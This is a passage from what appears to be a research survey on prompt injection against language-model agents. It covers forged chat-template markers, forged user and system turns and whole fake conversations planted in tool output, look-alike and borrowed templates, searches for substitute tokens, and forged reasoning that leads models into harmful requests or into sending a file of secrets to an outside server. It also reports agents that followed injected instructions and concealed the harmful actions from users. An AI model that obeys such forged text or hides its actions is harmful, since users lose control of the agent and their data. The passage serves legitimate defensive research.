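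Most of the advantage of nameless tokenization comes from the two tasks that require a marker's exact text. It is only slightly better than escaping at counting, and worse than masking and escaping at redaction. Yang and colleagues also caution that the blocks are synthetic, so the test doesn't show how often real messages contain markers. An application that sorts restaurant reviews could probably strip markers and lose nothing, but a coding agent that works on software for language models will regularly read files that contain them, and stripping would silently corrupt that text.

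Any of these methods that keeps the marker's text, or something close to it, leaves the attacker with a look-alike marker that can still fool the model.

### Hosted services

Companies that offer models over the internet run the tokenizer on their own servers, so outsiders can't see which tokens the model received. Both audits therefore leave these services out, and most of what is known about them comes from scattered observations.

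Carlini (2023), in *Little Bobby ‹|endoftext|›*, found that GPT-4 behaved as if an end-of-document marker typed in the user's message were not there. But when the model wrote the marker itself, it broke off and began an unrelated text about obesity. Carlini guessed that the chat software stopped generation only at the end-of-conversation token, while the model had also learned to start a new text after the end-of-document token. OpenAI replied that it was not worried about anyone exploiting this. Nameless tokenization would not prevent this behavior, since its guarantee covers only input text.

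In *Special characters causing text loss issues*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user reported that GPT-4 could not see any text placed between the brackets that OpenAI's markers use. When the user asked the model to repeat such text, it answered that the user hadn't provided any. This happened whatever the text said, so the service seems to have deleted anything shaped like a marker, even harmless text. Another user said this stops people from typing control tokens, but nobody from OpenAI confirmed it in the thread.

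Other services reject the text. Zhan and colleagues mention that tiktoken, OpenAI's public tokenizer library, has a setting for this. Rejection prevents forgery of the markers it covers, but it can make a tool useless for some work. In *Disallowed special token found*, a post on the forum of the coding-tool company Sourcegraph, krzysztop describes studying a repository that teaches how language models work. The assistant would not accept the repository's files as context because they contained markers. Someone replied that the block was a deliberate guard against prompt injection.

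These reports suggest that some hosted services prevent typed text from becoming control tokens, at least for their main markers. They don't establish that every service does this, or that tool and reasoning markers get the same treatment. The problem may extend beyond self-hosted models, since the abstract of *Token Injection*, a 2025 Black Hat Europe talk, reports that typed special tokens also disrupted model servers in managed deployments.

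## How much authority a forged marker carries

When a tokenizer splits forged markers into word pieces, how much less effective the attack becomes depends on whether the model responds to how a marker is written or to the control token and the vector it learned for that token in training.

Most experiments change a forged marker's text and its tokens together. In one test, *ChatInject* (2025) rewrote forged markers in characters that look nearly the same, and the success rate of attacks on a Qwen3 model fell from 54.8% to 17.5%. Either the new text or the new tokens could explain the drop. Zhan and colleagues separated the two effects by keeping the text fixed.

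### The same text as different tokens

Their main experiments use InjecAgent, a benchmark that pairs a user's request with a simulated tool result containing an attacker's instruction. In "direct harm" cases the instruction asks for a harmful action, and in "data stealing" cases it asks for the user's private data. The researchers put the instruction in a forged block that ends the tool result, opens a system message and then opens a new user message. They prepared four versions of each case:

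- **Real:** the forged markers reach the model as control tokens.
- **Split:** the same markers reach the model as ordinary word pieces.
- **Matched:** the markers are control tokens, as in the real version, but the software splits some ordinary words into unusually small pieces until the prompt has as many tokens as the split version.
- **Plain:** the attacker writes labels such as "System:" instead of markers.

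The first three versions contain exactly the same text. The matched version is necessary because splitting the markers adds between 7 and 33 tokens, and a longer, oddly divided prompt might weaken the attack by itself. Comparing the matched and split versions removes that difference. The identity gap is the difference in attack success rate (ASR) between them:

$$\Delta = \text{ASR}_{\text{matched}} - \text{ASR}_{\text{split}}$$

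On Llama-3.1-8B, the direct-harm attack succeeded in 97.8% of matched cases and 39.7% of split cases. Splitting led to about 230 fewer successes over 400 cases because the markers were no longer control tokens. The real version succeeded 98.2% of the time, so the extra tokens barely lowered the success rate.

If anything, this method underestimates the gap. The matched version splits ordinary words in ways the tokenizer never would, and any harm this does to the model's performance lowers the matched success rate. The effect is probably small. Zhan and colleagues cite *Broken Tokens?* (2025), which found that Qwen-2.5-7B keeps 93.4% of its performance on randomly tokenized input.

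| Model | Attack | Plain | Split | Matched | Real | Identity gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | Direct harm | 51.6% | 39.7% | 97.8% | 98.2% | 58.2 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | Data stealing | 53.4% | 49.1% | 99.2% | 99.5% | 50.2 |
| GLM-4.5 | Direct harm | 0.0% | 11.1% | 71.1% | 71.5% | 60.0 |
| GLM-4.5 | Data stealing | 8.0% | 27.2% | 92.7% | 92.3% | 65.5 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | Direct harm | 31.1% | 26.2% | 84.8% | 85.0% | 58.6 |
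| Seed-OSS-36B | Data stealing | 57.8% | 39.3% | 78.6% | 76.9% | 39.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Direct harm | 20.4% | 75.3% | 83.4% | 84.8% | 8.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | Data stealing | 41.6% | 89.5% | 90.0% | 90.9% | 0.5 |

In three of the four model families, the control tokens account for most of the attack's success. The result held on other samples of cases and when different software ran the models. It also held when the researchers put the extra tokens right beside the markers, although this reduced the gap on Llama to 44 points.

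The gap also appears on AgentDojo, where an attack must achieve its goal over several steps and succeeds less often. It was 10.3 points on Qwen3-8B and 6.8 points on the larger Qwen3-32B. In AgentDojo's banking tasks, splitting the markers reduced successful attacks on Llama from 22.5% to 6.7%, a much smaller drop in points than on InjecAgent.

Zhan and colleagues also built a forged block entirely from the tool markers that Hugging Face's option fails to split. The gap was between 9 and 20 points on the four tested models that have such markers. Leaving these tokens exposed therefore helps attackers, though this block was a weaker attack than the forged system message on every model.

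### The exception of Qwen3-8B

On Qwen3-8B, most of the attack's success comes from the markers' text. The direct-harm attack succeeded 20.4% of the time with plain labels and 75.3% of the time with split markers. Exact spelling also matters on this model. Capitalising the first letter of each split marker lowered the success rate by 39 percentage points, although the number of tokens stayed the same. On the other three families, the same change moved the success rate by less than five points.

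Llama-3.1 shows the opposite pattern. In one comparison, attacks succeeded 52.0% of the time with plain labels, 46.1% with misspelled markers, and 40.2% with correctly spelled markers that the tokenizer had split. An attacker who couldn't produce real control tokens would have done better against Llama in that test with plain labels than with imitations of the tokens.

Qwen3-8B normally writes out its reasoning before it acts. When the researchers turned this reasoning off, the success rate of the split version fell from 75.3% to 35.8%, and the identity gap grew from 8 points to 50. The real and matched versions did slightly better than before, so turning off reasoning didn't make the model worse at following injected instructions in general. In a repeat of the experiment, turning off reasoning raised the share of split cases in which the model called no tool from 25% to 64%.

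Zhan and colleagues conclude that the model obeys a real control token with little reasoning, but must infer from the text that a look-alike marker begins a new message. If so, reasoning makes this model easier to fool with text alone. The effect was weaker on Qwen3-32B, where turning off reasoning widened the gap from 18 points to 35.

Look-alike markers can also work on much stronger models. Edelman and colleagues combined them with text that reads like a genuine user request. Closed models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google then carried out the attacker's tasks 63% to 104% as often as they did for the real user.

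### A null result from a measurement with no room to fall

In an earlier experiment, reported in *Automating Agent Hijacking via Structural Template Injection*, Deng, Xiao and colleagues (2026) studied why their automated attack with forged markers worked on Qwen3-8B. They took cases where the attack succeeded and a plain injection failed, then split each marker into single characters. The probability of the attacker's tool call fell only from 100.00% to 99.99%. When they removed the markers' brackets, it fell to 0.05%. They concluded that the attack depends on the tag-like shape of the text and not on particular control tokens.

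Zhan and colleagues split the markers into single characters in their own cases and counted how often Qwen3-8B called the attacker's tool. The success rate was 54 percentage points lower than in a control with the same number of tokens. They then calculated a probability modelled on the one in the earlier study, using 209 cases chosen by the same two criteria. This probability fell only from 99.998% to 99.860% on Qwen3-8B, but from 95.5% to 55.7% on Llama-3.1.

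The probability on Qwen3-8B started above 99% in every selected case, so a small change in it could accompany a large change in behaviour. Zhan and colleagues also calculated it by making the model begin a tool call and then measuring which tool it favoured. This measure misses attacks that fail because the model would have answered without calling a tool.

The choice of cases doesn't explain the null result. With the ordinary split into word pieces, applying both criteria raised the identity gap on Qwen3-8B from 8.1 to 12.8 points. Deng and colleagues were partly right about this model, because the ordinary split leaves most of the attack intact. But their measurement would have given much the same result if they had been wrong, and their conclusion doesn't extend to the other model families.

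### The learned vector

Zhan and colleagues tested whether a control token's authority comes from its number or from its learned vector. They kept the token sequence from the real version and replaced only the vectors that the model received at the forged markers' positions. An attacker who controls only text can't do this, but the test shows which of the two the model responds to.

| Vector at the marker's position | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B |
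|---|---|---|
| The control token's own vector | 98.2% | 84.1% |
| A different control token's vector | 96.1% | 86.9% |
| The most similar ordinary token's vector | 98.4% | 78.2% |
| The average of the marker's word pieces | 58.4% | 76.9% |
| No replacement, marker split into word pieces | 39.8% | 78.2% |

The control token's number does not matter, since the attack on Llama works as well with an ordinary token's vector in its place. The vector also does not have to belong to a token that marks message boundaries. The different control token used for Llama normally marks calls to built-in tools, and the one used for Qwen marks the end of a text. This suggests that the models learned something fairly general from control tokens, perhaps that whatever follows is part of the conversation's structure. The figures for Qwen3-8B are weaker evidence, because its lowest success rate is close to its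 highest.

Zhan and colleagues traced this authority to instruction tuning, the fine-tuning that produces an assistant. Before this training, models don't stop at the end of a turn, so counting their tool calls would not give a fair comparison. The researchers therefore gave each model the start of a tool call and compared its scores for the attacker's tool and the user's tool. They used logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities. Using 200 cases, they measured how much more the matched version favoured the attacker's tool than the split version did:

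| Model | Before instruction tuning | After instruction tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | +0.15 | +7.82 |
| Qwen3-8B | −0.46 | +0.68 |
| Seed-OSS-36B | −2.60 | +0.33 |

An increase of 0.68 roughly doubles the odds that a model chooses the attacker's tool over the user's. In all three models, instruction tuning shifted the preference towards real control tokens, probably because these tokens appear only at genuine message boundaries during this training, so a model learns to rely on them.

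The logit differences don't predict how well attacks work. Seed-OSS-36B has the smallest difference after tuning but an identity gap of 59 points on direct harm, compared with 8 points for Qwen3-8B. The logit test made every model begin its tool call in Qwen's format, which may have affected Seed-OSS-36B's result.

If the authority comes from the vector, attackers may find other tokens with a similar effect. Zhan and colleagues tested this against a tokenizer that splits every marker. On Llama-3.1, the best of six alternative spellings chosen in advance succeeded 52.8% of the time. An automated search for substitutes raised this to 92.2%, compared with 98.0% when the tokenizer did not split markers. Across the four model families, the search came within 2 to 12 percentage points of the success rate without splitting on direct harm. In three of them, the best substitutes were ordinary tokens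 with vectors similar to those of the control tokens. Splitting the markers therefore stops an attacker who copies the published template, but offers much less protection against one who can test many alternatives on the same model.

### Attack rates under nameless tokenization

Yang and colleagues' tokenizer also turns forged markers into look-alikes, and they measured how much this reduced attacks on five open-weight models. Each user message contained a text to classify or a passage to answer a question about, followed by an injected instruction to disregard everything earlier and print a particular string. The attacks differed only in the markers around this instruction.

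When the system message only described the task, forged markers worked nearly as well without real control tokens as with them. The injected instruction succeeded 62.4% of the time without markers. A forged user message succeeded 99.9% of the time with standard tokenization and 92.8% with nameless tokenization. By this measure, the markers' appearance adds about 30 points and the control tokens another 7. Misspelled markers succeeded 93.0% of the time, about the same as correctly spelled ones with nameless tokenization. With a second injected instruction, which posed as a security check, the real control tokens gave no advantage.

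The researchers then warned the model in the system message to treat the user message as data and ignore any instructions in it. The table gives success rates for the first injected instruction, with and without this warning. "Real" means a forged user message under standard tokenization, and "look-alike" means the same text under nameless tokenization.

| Model | No warning: no markers | No warning: real | No warning: look-alike | Warning: no markers | Warning: real | Warning: look-alike |
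|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 63.2% | 100.0% | 99.7% | 3.7% | 98.3% | 50.0% |
| Ministral-3-8B | 3.0% | 100.0% | 67.2% | 0.0% | 99.0% | 23.3% |
| Gemma-4-31B | 57.8% | 99.7% | 99.0% | 0.0% | 8.1% | 2.4% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 89.9% | 100.0% | 98.0% | 65.2% | 45.9% | 41.2% |
| gpt-oss-20b | 98.0% | 100.0% | 100.0% | 99.3% | 98.3% | 100.0% |

On Llama and Ministral, the warning stops nearly all injections without markers but almost no forged user messages that use real control tokens. With the warning in place, nameless tokenization cuts the success rate of these forgeries by 48 points on Llama and 76 on Ministral. The warning protects Gemma with either tokenizer and has no effect on gpt-oss-20b.

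Without the warning, nearly all of the 7-point average gain comes from Ministral. The other four models already obey look-alike markers at least 98% of the time, so real control tokens can't add much.

The success rate of forged tool results fell from 33.1% to 7.4%. Only two of the models have a tool role, and the attack never worked on Ministral, so the entire drop comes from Qwen3.8-27B, where the attack's success rate fell from 66.2% to 14.5%. With the warning in place, its success rate there fell from 53.4% to 0.7%.

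Forged user messages worked more often when the markers' text was kept than when the markers were deleted. Without the warning, their average success rate was 92.8% with nameless tokenization, which keeps the text, and 74.6% with deletion. On Ministral, the rates were 67.2% and 7.8%. Deletion removes the markers' appearance as well as the control tokens.

### Why the two studies give such different estimates

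Both studies tested Llama-3.1-8B, so a difference in models can't fully explain their different results. One of the other forged blocks that Zhan and colleagues tried closely resembles the forged user message in the tokenization study. Each ends the current message, adds a short fake reply from the assistant and then opens a user message with the attacker's instruction. On Llama, real control tokens added 55 points to the success rate in Zhan and colleagues' study and 0.3 points in the tokenization study.

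The forged text was in a tool result in the first study and in the user's message in the second. Text in a user message already has the user's authority, so the attacker only has to make the model treat the injected instruction as the current request. Look-alike markers are enough for that. In a tool result, the attacker also has to make the model attribute the instruction to someone with more authority.

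The experiment with the warning supports this explanation. Adding the one-sentence warning increased the value of real control tokens on Llama from 0.3 to 48 points, close to the figure for tool results, with the same model and attack. The warning gives the user message roughly the status that a tool result has by default. The studies also defined success differently, and it may be easier to make a model print a string than call a harmful tool, but this can't explain the effect of the warning.

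An identity gap therefore depends on the model, the situation and the form of the attack. It will be small if the model obeys look-alike markers or resists real ones. On Qwen3-8B, the forged block with the assistant's reply had no gap, as every version succeeded about 94% of the time, while another forged block had a gap of 19 points.

For forged system messages, the studies disagree about the direction of the effect. Zhan and colleagues found that splitting the markers in tool results reduced success on Llama from 98.2% to 39.7%. Yang and colleagues tested user messages without the warning and found that nameless tokenization raised success on Llama from 25.7% to 90.9%. Across their five models, average success rose from 46.9% to 68.0%. Success rose on Llama, Gemma and Ministral but fell sharply on Qwen3.8-27B.

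Yang and colleagues point out that when the forged boundary fails, the text stays in the user message that the model is answering. The injected instruction then comes from the user instead of the system, which helps the attacker if the model gives user messages more weight. Llama seems to do so. Balp-Straffon, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *How Language Models Choose Sides*, found that Llama followed the system message in only 10% of direct conflicts with the user. This tendency may be common. Laddha, Pradhan and Srivastava (2026), in *Position, Role or Label?*, tested 14 Qwen and gpt-oss models on tasks that involved calling tools or writing files. When a policy at the start of the conversation conflicted with another instruction, the models followed the policy less often if it was a real system or developer message than if it was a user message with a written label.

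This explains why the attack improves when the forged system message becomes ordinary user text. Deleting the markers from the user message also raised the attack's success on Llama, to 68.2%, so the increase isn't specific to nameless tokenization. The explanation doesn't account for why a forged system message with real control tokens worked 98.2% of the time on Llama in one study and 25.7% in the other, and neither study isolates the cause.

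## Forged conversations inside tool output

An attacker who can forge markers can fake a whole conversation, not just a single message. The stranger's email could contain one in which the assistant has already summarised the email and the user is now asking for a bank transfer.

### How the forgery works

The email starts with ordinary text, followed by markers that seem to end the tool result. Next is a forged assistant reply to the user's original request, which makes that task look finished. Then comes a forged user message containing the attacker's request. The application still adds its own closing marker after the attacker's text, so the forged conversation must end in a way that fits this marker.

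Models tend to answer the latest user message, so an attacker benefits from forging one. *Separator Injection Attack* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2025) measured this tendency in four models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Each model received two tasks in one user message, and its preference was scored from 1 (only the first task) to −1 (only the second). Inserting a marker for a new user message between the tasks lowered the average score from 0.25 to −0.91. Such markers also raised the success rate of hand-written injections by an average of 18.2 percentage points.

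Training in the instruction hierarchy may make such forgeries more valuable. Many attacks try to get a model to ignore the hierarchy, but a forged user message relies on the model obeying it, as Edelman and colleagues point out. Suppose a model follows the user's instructions at a rate $u$, and follows instructions that it recognises as tool output at a rate $t$. If it mistakes a forged user message for a real one in a share $s$ of cases, the attack succeeds at a rate of

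$$s\,u + (1-s)\,t = t + s\,(u - t)$$

A plain injection succeeds at the rate $t$. A forged user turn fools the model with probability $s$ and then succeeds at the rate $u$. Otherwise it succeeds at the rate $t$, so forging the turn adds $s(u-t)$ to the success rate. Hierarchy training lowers $t$ and is meant to keep $u$ high, which increases the advantage of posing as the user over a plain injection. The forgery's total success rate rises only if the training also makes the model more obedient to users or easier to fool.

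Training can also lower $s$ if the examples include forged exchanges, as StruQ's do. Li and colleagues compared StruQ with a filter for markers and a reminder of the original task, and found StruQ the most effective overall.

### Two benchmarks

Most measurements of this attack use InjecAgent or AgentDojo. InjecAgent checks whether the model calls the attacker's tool, while AgentDojo runs the agent in a simulated environment that its actions can change. *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) describes AgentDojo's four domains: office work, banking, travel and the messaging service Slack. Each of its more than 900 tests combines a user's task with an attacker's task. The injections appear where a stranger's text normally would, such as in the body of an email. A program then inspects the environment to check, for example, whether the agent transferred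 money as the attacker intended.

*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (2026) objects that the tasks in such benchmarks are mostly static, so an attacker can succeed with text that doesn't adapt to what the tools return. It also criticises checking only the outcome and not the steps that led to it.

### What the markers add

*ChatInject*, which appeared at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2026, tested nine models on these benchmarks. The attacker could change a tool result but could not see the user's request. The researchers compared four versions of each attack:

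- **Plain instruction:** a line telling the model to ignore all earlier instructions, followed by the attacker's instruction.
- **Forged messages:** the same line in a forged system message and the same instruction in a forged user message.
- **Plain dialogue:** an invented seven-turn conversation, with the speakers' roles written as ordinary words.
- **Forged dialogue:** the same conversation with the model's own markers around each turn.

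GPT-4.1 wrote the dialogues. In each one, the user explains why the request is necessary and breaks it into harmless-looking parts, and the assistant agrees to carry it out. The table gives the success rates for the six open-weight models.

| Model | Benchmark | Plain instruction | Forged messages | Plain dialogue | Forged dialogue |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-235B | InjecAgent | 8.5% | 39.4% | 10.7% | 65.9% |
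| Qwen3-235B | AgentDojo | 17.5% | 54.8% | 60.9% | 80.5% |
| gpt-oss-120b | InjecAgent | 0.0% | 14.2% | 0.1% | 16.9% |
| gpt-oss-120b | AgentDojo | 0.3% | 51.4% | 3.6% | 55.5% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | InjecAgent | 50.1% | 79.4% | 16.6% | 88.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | AgentDojo | 1.0% | 17.2% | 1.8% | 11.1% |
| GLM-4.5 | InjecAgent | 0.0% | 57.3% | 0.1% | 71.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | AgentDojo | 0.3% | 20.3% | 17.5% | 48.1% |
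| Kimi-K2 | InjecAgent | 15.7% | 67.4% | 17.2% | 61.0% |
| Kimi-K2 | AgentDojo | 5.9% | 29.3% | 12.3% | 13.9% |
| Grok-2 | InjecAgent | 16.5% | 17.7% | 1.6% | 10.4% |
| Grok-2 | AgentDojo | 6.1% | 19.3% | 23.7% | 24.7% |

On AgentDojo, the plain instruction succeeded 5.2% of the time on average, and putting it into forged messages raised this to 32.1%. On InjecAgent, the same change roughly tripled the average, from 15.1% to 45.9%. Comparing the two dialogue versions tests the effect of the markers more cleanly, because both name the speakers and use the same words. Adding markers to the dialogue raised the average from 20.0% to 39.0% on AgentDojo and from 7.7% to 52.3% on InjecAgent.

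The invented story sometimes works without markers. On AgentDojo, it raised the attack success rate against Qwen3 from 17.5% to 60.9%. But against Llama 4 and Kimi-K2 on the same benchmark, the longer forged dialogue did worse than two short forged messages.

Plain instructions almost never worked on gpt-oss or GLM-4.5, but for each model, forged messages succeeded in more than half of cases on one of the two benchmarks. A model's resistance to plain injections is therefore a poor predictor of its resistance to forged ones. This pattern matches what the argument about hierarchy training predicts but doesn't prove it, because the models also differ in many other ways.

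The markers had little effect on Grok-2 in InjecAgent. Grok-2's template uses one separator followed by ordinary words such as "System" and "Human", and the researchers suggest that this gives a forged message less authority. But the same markers tripled the attack's success rate on Grok-2 in AgentDojo, so a simple template doesn't reliably protect a model.

These figures may combine two ways of creating a false identity. The researchers reached the models through hosted services, which could have turned the forged markers into control tokens or split them into word pieces. Which of these happened could affect the results a lot, since Zhan and colleagues measured an identity gap of about 60 points on GLM-4.5.

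### What happens to the user's task

A forged conversation often makes the agent abandon the user's task. In AgentDojo, Qwen3 completed 80.7% of the users' tasks without an attack, 50.9% when the tool output contained a plain instruction, and 28.3% when the tool output contained forged messages.

A forged conversation can make the attack easier to notice. In *Will the User Ever Know?*, Lee, Kim and Lee (2026) repeated the attack with forged messages on all 949 AgentDojo tests and had another model judge whether the agent's final reply revealed what it had done. On Llama 3.3 70B, the attack succeeded in 32.1% of tests, but it succeeded without being revealed in only 2.6%. The agent usually stopped after the attacker's task, so its reply described that task. On Qwen3, about half of the successful attacks stayed hidden.

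Users can't count on this warning. When Lee and colleagues added text that steered the agent back to the user's task, hidden successes on Llama rose to 26.3% of tests.

### Templates borrowed from other models

An attacker may not know which model an agent uses, or the model's template may be secret. *ChatInject* also tested attacks that used the wrong model's markers. On the open-weight models, these usually worked less well than attacks with the right markers, and on InjecAgent they often did worse than a plain instruction. They were more successful on AgentDojo. Attacks tended to succeed more often when the borrowed template was more similar to the model's own. The researchers estimated this similarity from how smaller models in the same families represented the templates internally.

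An attacker can copy several templates at once instead of choosing one. On the three models tested this way, these mixtures worked more often than a plain instruction.

The researchers also tried borrowed templates on three closed models. For each model, the table compares the template of a related open-weight model from the same company with the most successful of the other templates.

| Closed model | Benchmark | Plain instruction | Relative's template | Best other template |
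|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | InjecAgent | 9.6% | 23.6% (gpt-oss) | 31.7% (Qwen3) |
| GPT-4o | AgentDojo | 6.4% | 40.1% (gpt-oss) | 31.4% (Kimi-K2) |
| Grok-3 | InjecAgent | 2.3% | 19.7% (Grok-2) | 50.9% (Gemma 3) |
| Grok-3 | AgentDojo | 8.2% | 37.0% (Grok-2) | 33.2% (Qwen3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | InjecAgent | 1.4% | 20.2% (Gemma 3) | 27.4% (Qwen3) |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | AgentDojo | 8.2% | 10.3% (Gemma 3) | 10.1% (Qwen3) |

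Keeping a template secret therefore gives little protection. The researchers infer that closed models use formats close to those of their open relatives, but the evidence is mixed. The open relative's template was the most successful on AgentDojo, though only barely for Gemini, and it was never the most successful on InjecAgent. Against Gemini on AgentDojo, five of the seven borrowed templates did worse than a plain instruction.

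A misspelled marker can keep more of its effect than one that looks correct to a human reader. When the markers were rewritten in nearly identical Unicode characters, the attack's success rate on AgentDojo fell to almost exactly that of a plain instruction on Qwen3, gpt-oss (0.3%) and Llama 4 (1.5%). When a tenth of the markers' characters were changed at random instead, the attack still beat a plain instruction on all three models.

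People attacking agents by hand also forge conversations. Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?*, report on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models. A successful attack had to cause a harmful action and usually also keep the agent from mentioning it in its final reply. Overall success rates ranged from 0.5% on Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% on Gemini 2.5 Pro.

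The organisers then replayed a selection of successful attacks on all the models. Fake delimiters and fake user or assistant messages were among the three strategies that transferred best, each succeeding about 30% of the time. This is much higher than the overall rates because the selection contained only attacks that had already worked, most of which came from the weaker models.

### Defences that change the prompt

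*ChatInject* tested three defences of this kind on Qwen3 and Grok-3. One warned the model about instructions in tool output, one put delimiters around that output, and one repeated the user's request after it. Against each defence, forged messages still succeeded more often than a plain instruction did against an undefended model. Two detectors that screened tool output reduced successful attacks, but they discarded the entire tool result whenever they flagged something, so the agent could not finish many of the users' tasks.

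Lee and colleagues got a very different result for one of these defences. The table shows how often forged messages succeeded in their tests. Task Shield, the last defence in the table, checks whether each tool call serves the user's task before allowing it.

| Defence | Qwen3-235B | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 17.1% | 32.1% | 17.5% |
| Warning | 6.1% | 31.3% | 16.5% |
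| Delimiters | 11.9% | 27.6% | 12.3% |
| Repeating the user's request | 1.8% | 3.0% | 2.6% |
| Detector | 0.0% | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Task Shield | 2.2% | 5.4% | 0.3% |

Repetition probably works because it puts a real request after the forged one, so the attacker's request is no longer the latest. Repetition was much less effective against an urgent note that claimed to come from the user but contained no forged markers. On Qwen3, the note's success rate fell only from 37.6% to 34.3%. Without a defence, the note succeeded more often than the forged messages on two of the three models.

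Forged messages succeeded against undefended Qwen3 54.8% of the time in the earlier study, but 17.1% of the time in Lee and colleagues' study. Lee and colleagues included AgentDojo's 560 office tests, which the earlier study left out. This doesn't explain the whole gap, because even if all their successes had come from the 389 tests that the studies share, the rate on those would be only 42%. Lee and colleagues also ran Qwen3 on their own machines instead of through a hosted service, which may have changed how the markers reached the model. It is therefore unclear whether repetition would work as well where the undefended attack is stronger.

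### Comparing the forged user with the real one

The newest measurements, from October 2026, cover more recent closed models. A model may refuse some AgentDojo tasks no matter who asks, such as forwarding a security code to someone else and then deleting the email that contained it. Edelman and colleagues therefore compared the forged user with the real one on every model, as in the GPT-5.4 example given earlier.

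For each model, the researchers drew more than a hundred random pairs of tasks from AgentDojo's office domain. In the control condition, the user asked for the ordinary task and, once it was finished, for the attacker's task. In the attack condition, the user asked only for the ordinary task, and the request for the attacker's task came from a forged conversation in the tool result.

Dividing the attack's success rate by the control rate largely removes the effect of tasks the model would refuse anyway. In the formula above, if the model never obeys text it recognises as tool output, then $t = 0$, and the ratio is $su/u = s$. The ratio then estimates how often the model mistakes the forgery for text from the real user, provided that the model is no better at spotting forged requests when it would otherwise carry them out.

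| Model | Real user | Forged user | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 28.6% | 29.7% | 103.6% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 46.9% | 45.2% | 96.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 49.8% | 47.8% | 96.2% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 66.6% | 61.7% | 92.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 65.5% | 43.2% | 65.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 34.8% | 22.0% | 63.1% |

Models rank differently by this ratio than by the unadjusted success rate. Claude Opus 5 carried out fewer of the attacker's tasks than Claude Sonnet 5 because it seldom carried out these tasks for anyone, but it made almost no distinction between the forged user and the real one. (Edelman and colleagues attribute its ratio of over 100% to chance.) The unadjusted rate still matters to someone deciding whether to deploy a model, since a refused task does no damage, but it is a poor guide to what would happen if the attacker asked for something that users often request.

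### Attacks that ask for ordinary things

A second test environment addresses that case. Edelman and colleagues drew the user's and the attacker's tasks from the same pool of 24, covering bank accounts, documents, calendars, email and climate control. In each task, the model looks something up with one tool and then takes one of two actions, depending on what it finds. Doing nothing is never the right answer, and no two tasks in a setting have the same answer, so the model's action shows whose request it followed.

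Without an attack, every model chose the right action more than 95% of the time. The forged conversation succeeded as follows:

| Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 100% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 100% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 98.8% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 98.5% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.5% |

Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5 had the lowest ratios in AgentDojo but showed almost no resistance here. They may resist a forged request more when its content looks malicious, in which case their AgentDojo ratios would underestimate the ratios for ordinary requests. That doesn't explain Gemini 3.1 Pro, which resisted more here than in AgentDojo. Resistance in one environment evidently doesn't carry over to another.

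### How much freedom the attacker had

These tests gave the attacker more freedom than AgentDojo normally does. The attacker could insert any text into the tool result, but the tokenizer split every forged marker into word pieces, so the models never received a real marker. The forged conversation also repeated the agent's first tool call, which a real attacker would have to predict.

AgentDojo normally writes tool results in YAML, a data format similar to JSON, and escapes the text in them. Escaping substitutes codes for characters with a special function in YAML, such as quotation marks and line breaks. A forged message then becomes part of one long quoted string and looks less like a separate turn.

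Edelman and colleagues repeated the attack with escaped output on GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 5. In YAML, it still worked on GPT-5.4 but failed on Claude Opus 5. In JSON, with quotation marks and line breaks escaped, it worked on both.

| Model | Format | Real user | Forged user | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | YAML | 57.3% | 49.6% | 86.6% | 76.7–95.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | JSON | 57.5% | 47.5% | 82.6% | 74.6–90.4% |
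| Claude Opus 5 | JSON | 32.7% | 27.3% | 83.6% | 75.6–91.8% |

Escaping therefore seems to weaken the attack somewhat, but a model can still treat a quoted string as a message from its user. The attack failed on Claude Opus 5 in YAML, but another version of it might have succeeded.

The researchers also found that attack text could exploit AgentDojo's own software and succeed before the agent had done anything. This was possible for more than 60% of all task pairs. They did not use the flaw, but anyone who optimises attacks against AgentDojo's default setup would need to check that a high success rate reflects the model's behaviour and not this flaw.

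## Text that imitates a role without using a tag

An attacker can also leave out markers and write the request for a bank transfer in the style of a user or of the model's own reasoning. If the model treats such text as the user's or its own, it must be identifying the source by something other than tags.

Ye and colleagues argue that a model judges which role text comes from mostly by its style. They use the term "role confusion" for cases where a model internally attributes text to a role other than its true one, and they hold that the text then gains the authority of the role it sounds like. They tested this with an attack that should work only if the attribution fails, and with a way to read the attribution from inside the model.

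### Forged reasoning

A reasoning model writes out private reasoning before it answers. It then acts on its conclusions without deriving them again, since otherwise the reasoning would be useless. The model may therefore trust text that passes for its own reasoning even more than a user's message. Ye and colleagues first exploited this in late 2025, when they entered and won a contest that OpenAI held to find weaknesses in its models.

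In one attack, a second language model writes a paragraph in the target's reasoning style, ending with the conclusion that a harmful request is allowed. The attacker submits this paragraph with the request only once, has no access to the target's weights, and does not revise the text after a failure.

The first test used StrongREJECT, a set of 313 harmful requests, in ordinary chat, where the user is the attacker and gains authority by posing as the model. In the second test, an agent with access to a command line had to summarise a Wikipedia page. The page contained a hidden command to send a file of secrets to an outside server, either alone or with forged reasoning to support it. The user warned the agent about malicious commands in the page, and an attack counted as successful if the agent tried to send the file.

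| Setting | Models | Without forged reasoning | With forged reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | gpt-oss-20b, gpt-oss-120b, o4-mini | 0–4% | over 80% |
| Chat | GPT-5 nano, mini and full | 0–4% | 17–52% |
| Agent | gpt-oss-20b | 26% | 56–70% |
| Agent | All others tested | 0–2% | 56–70% |

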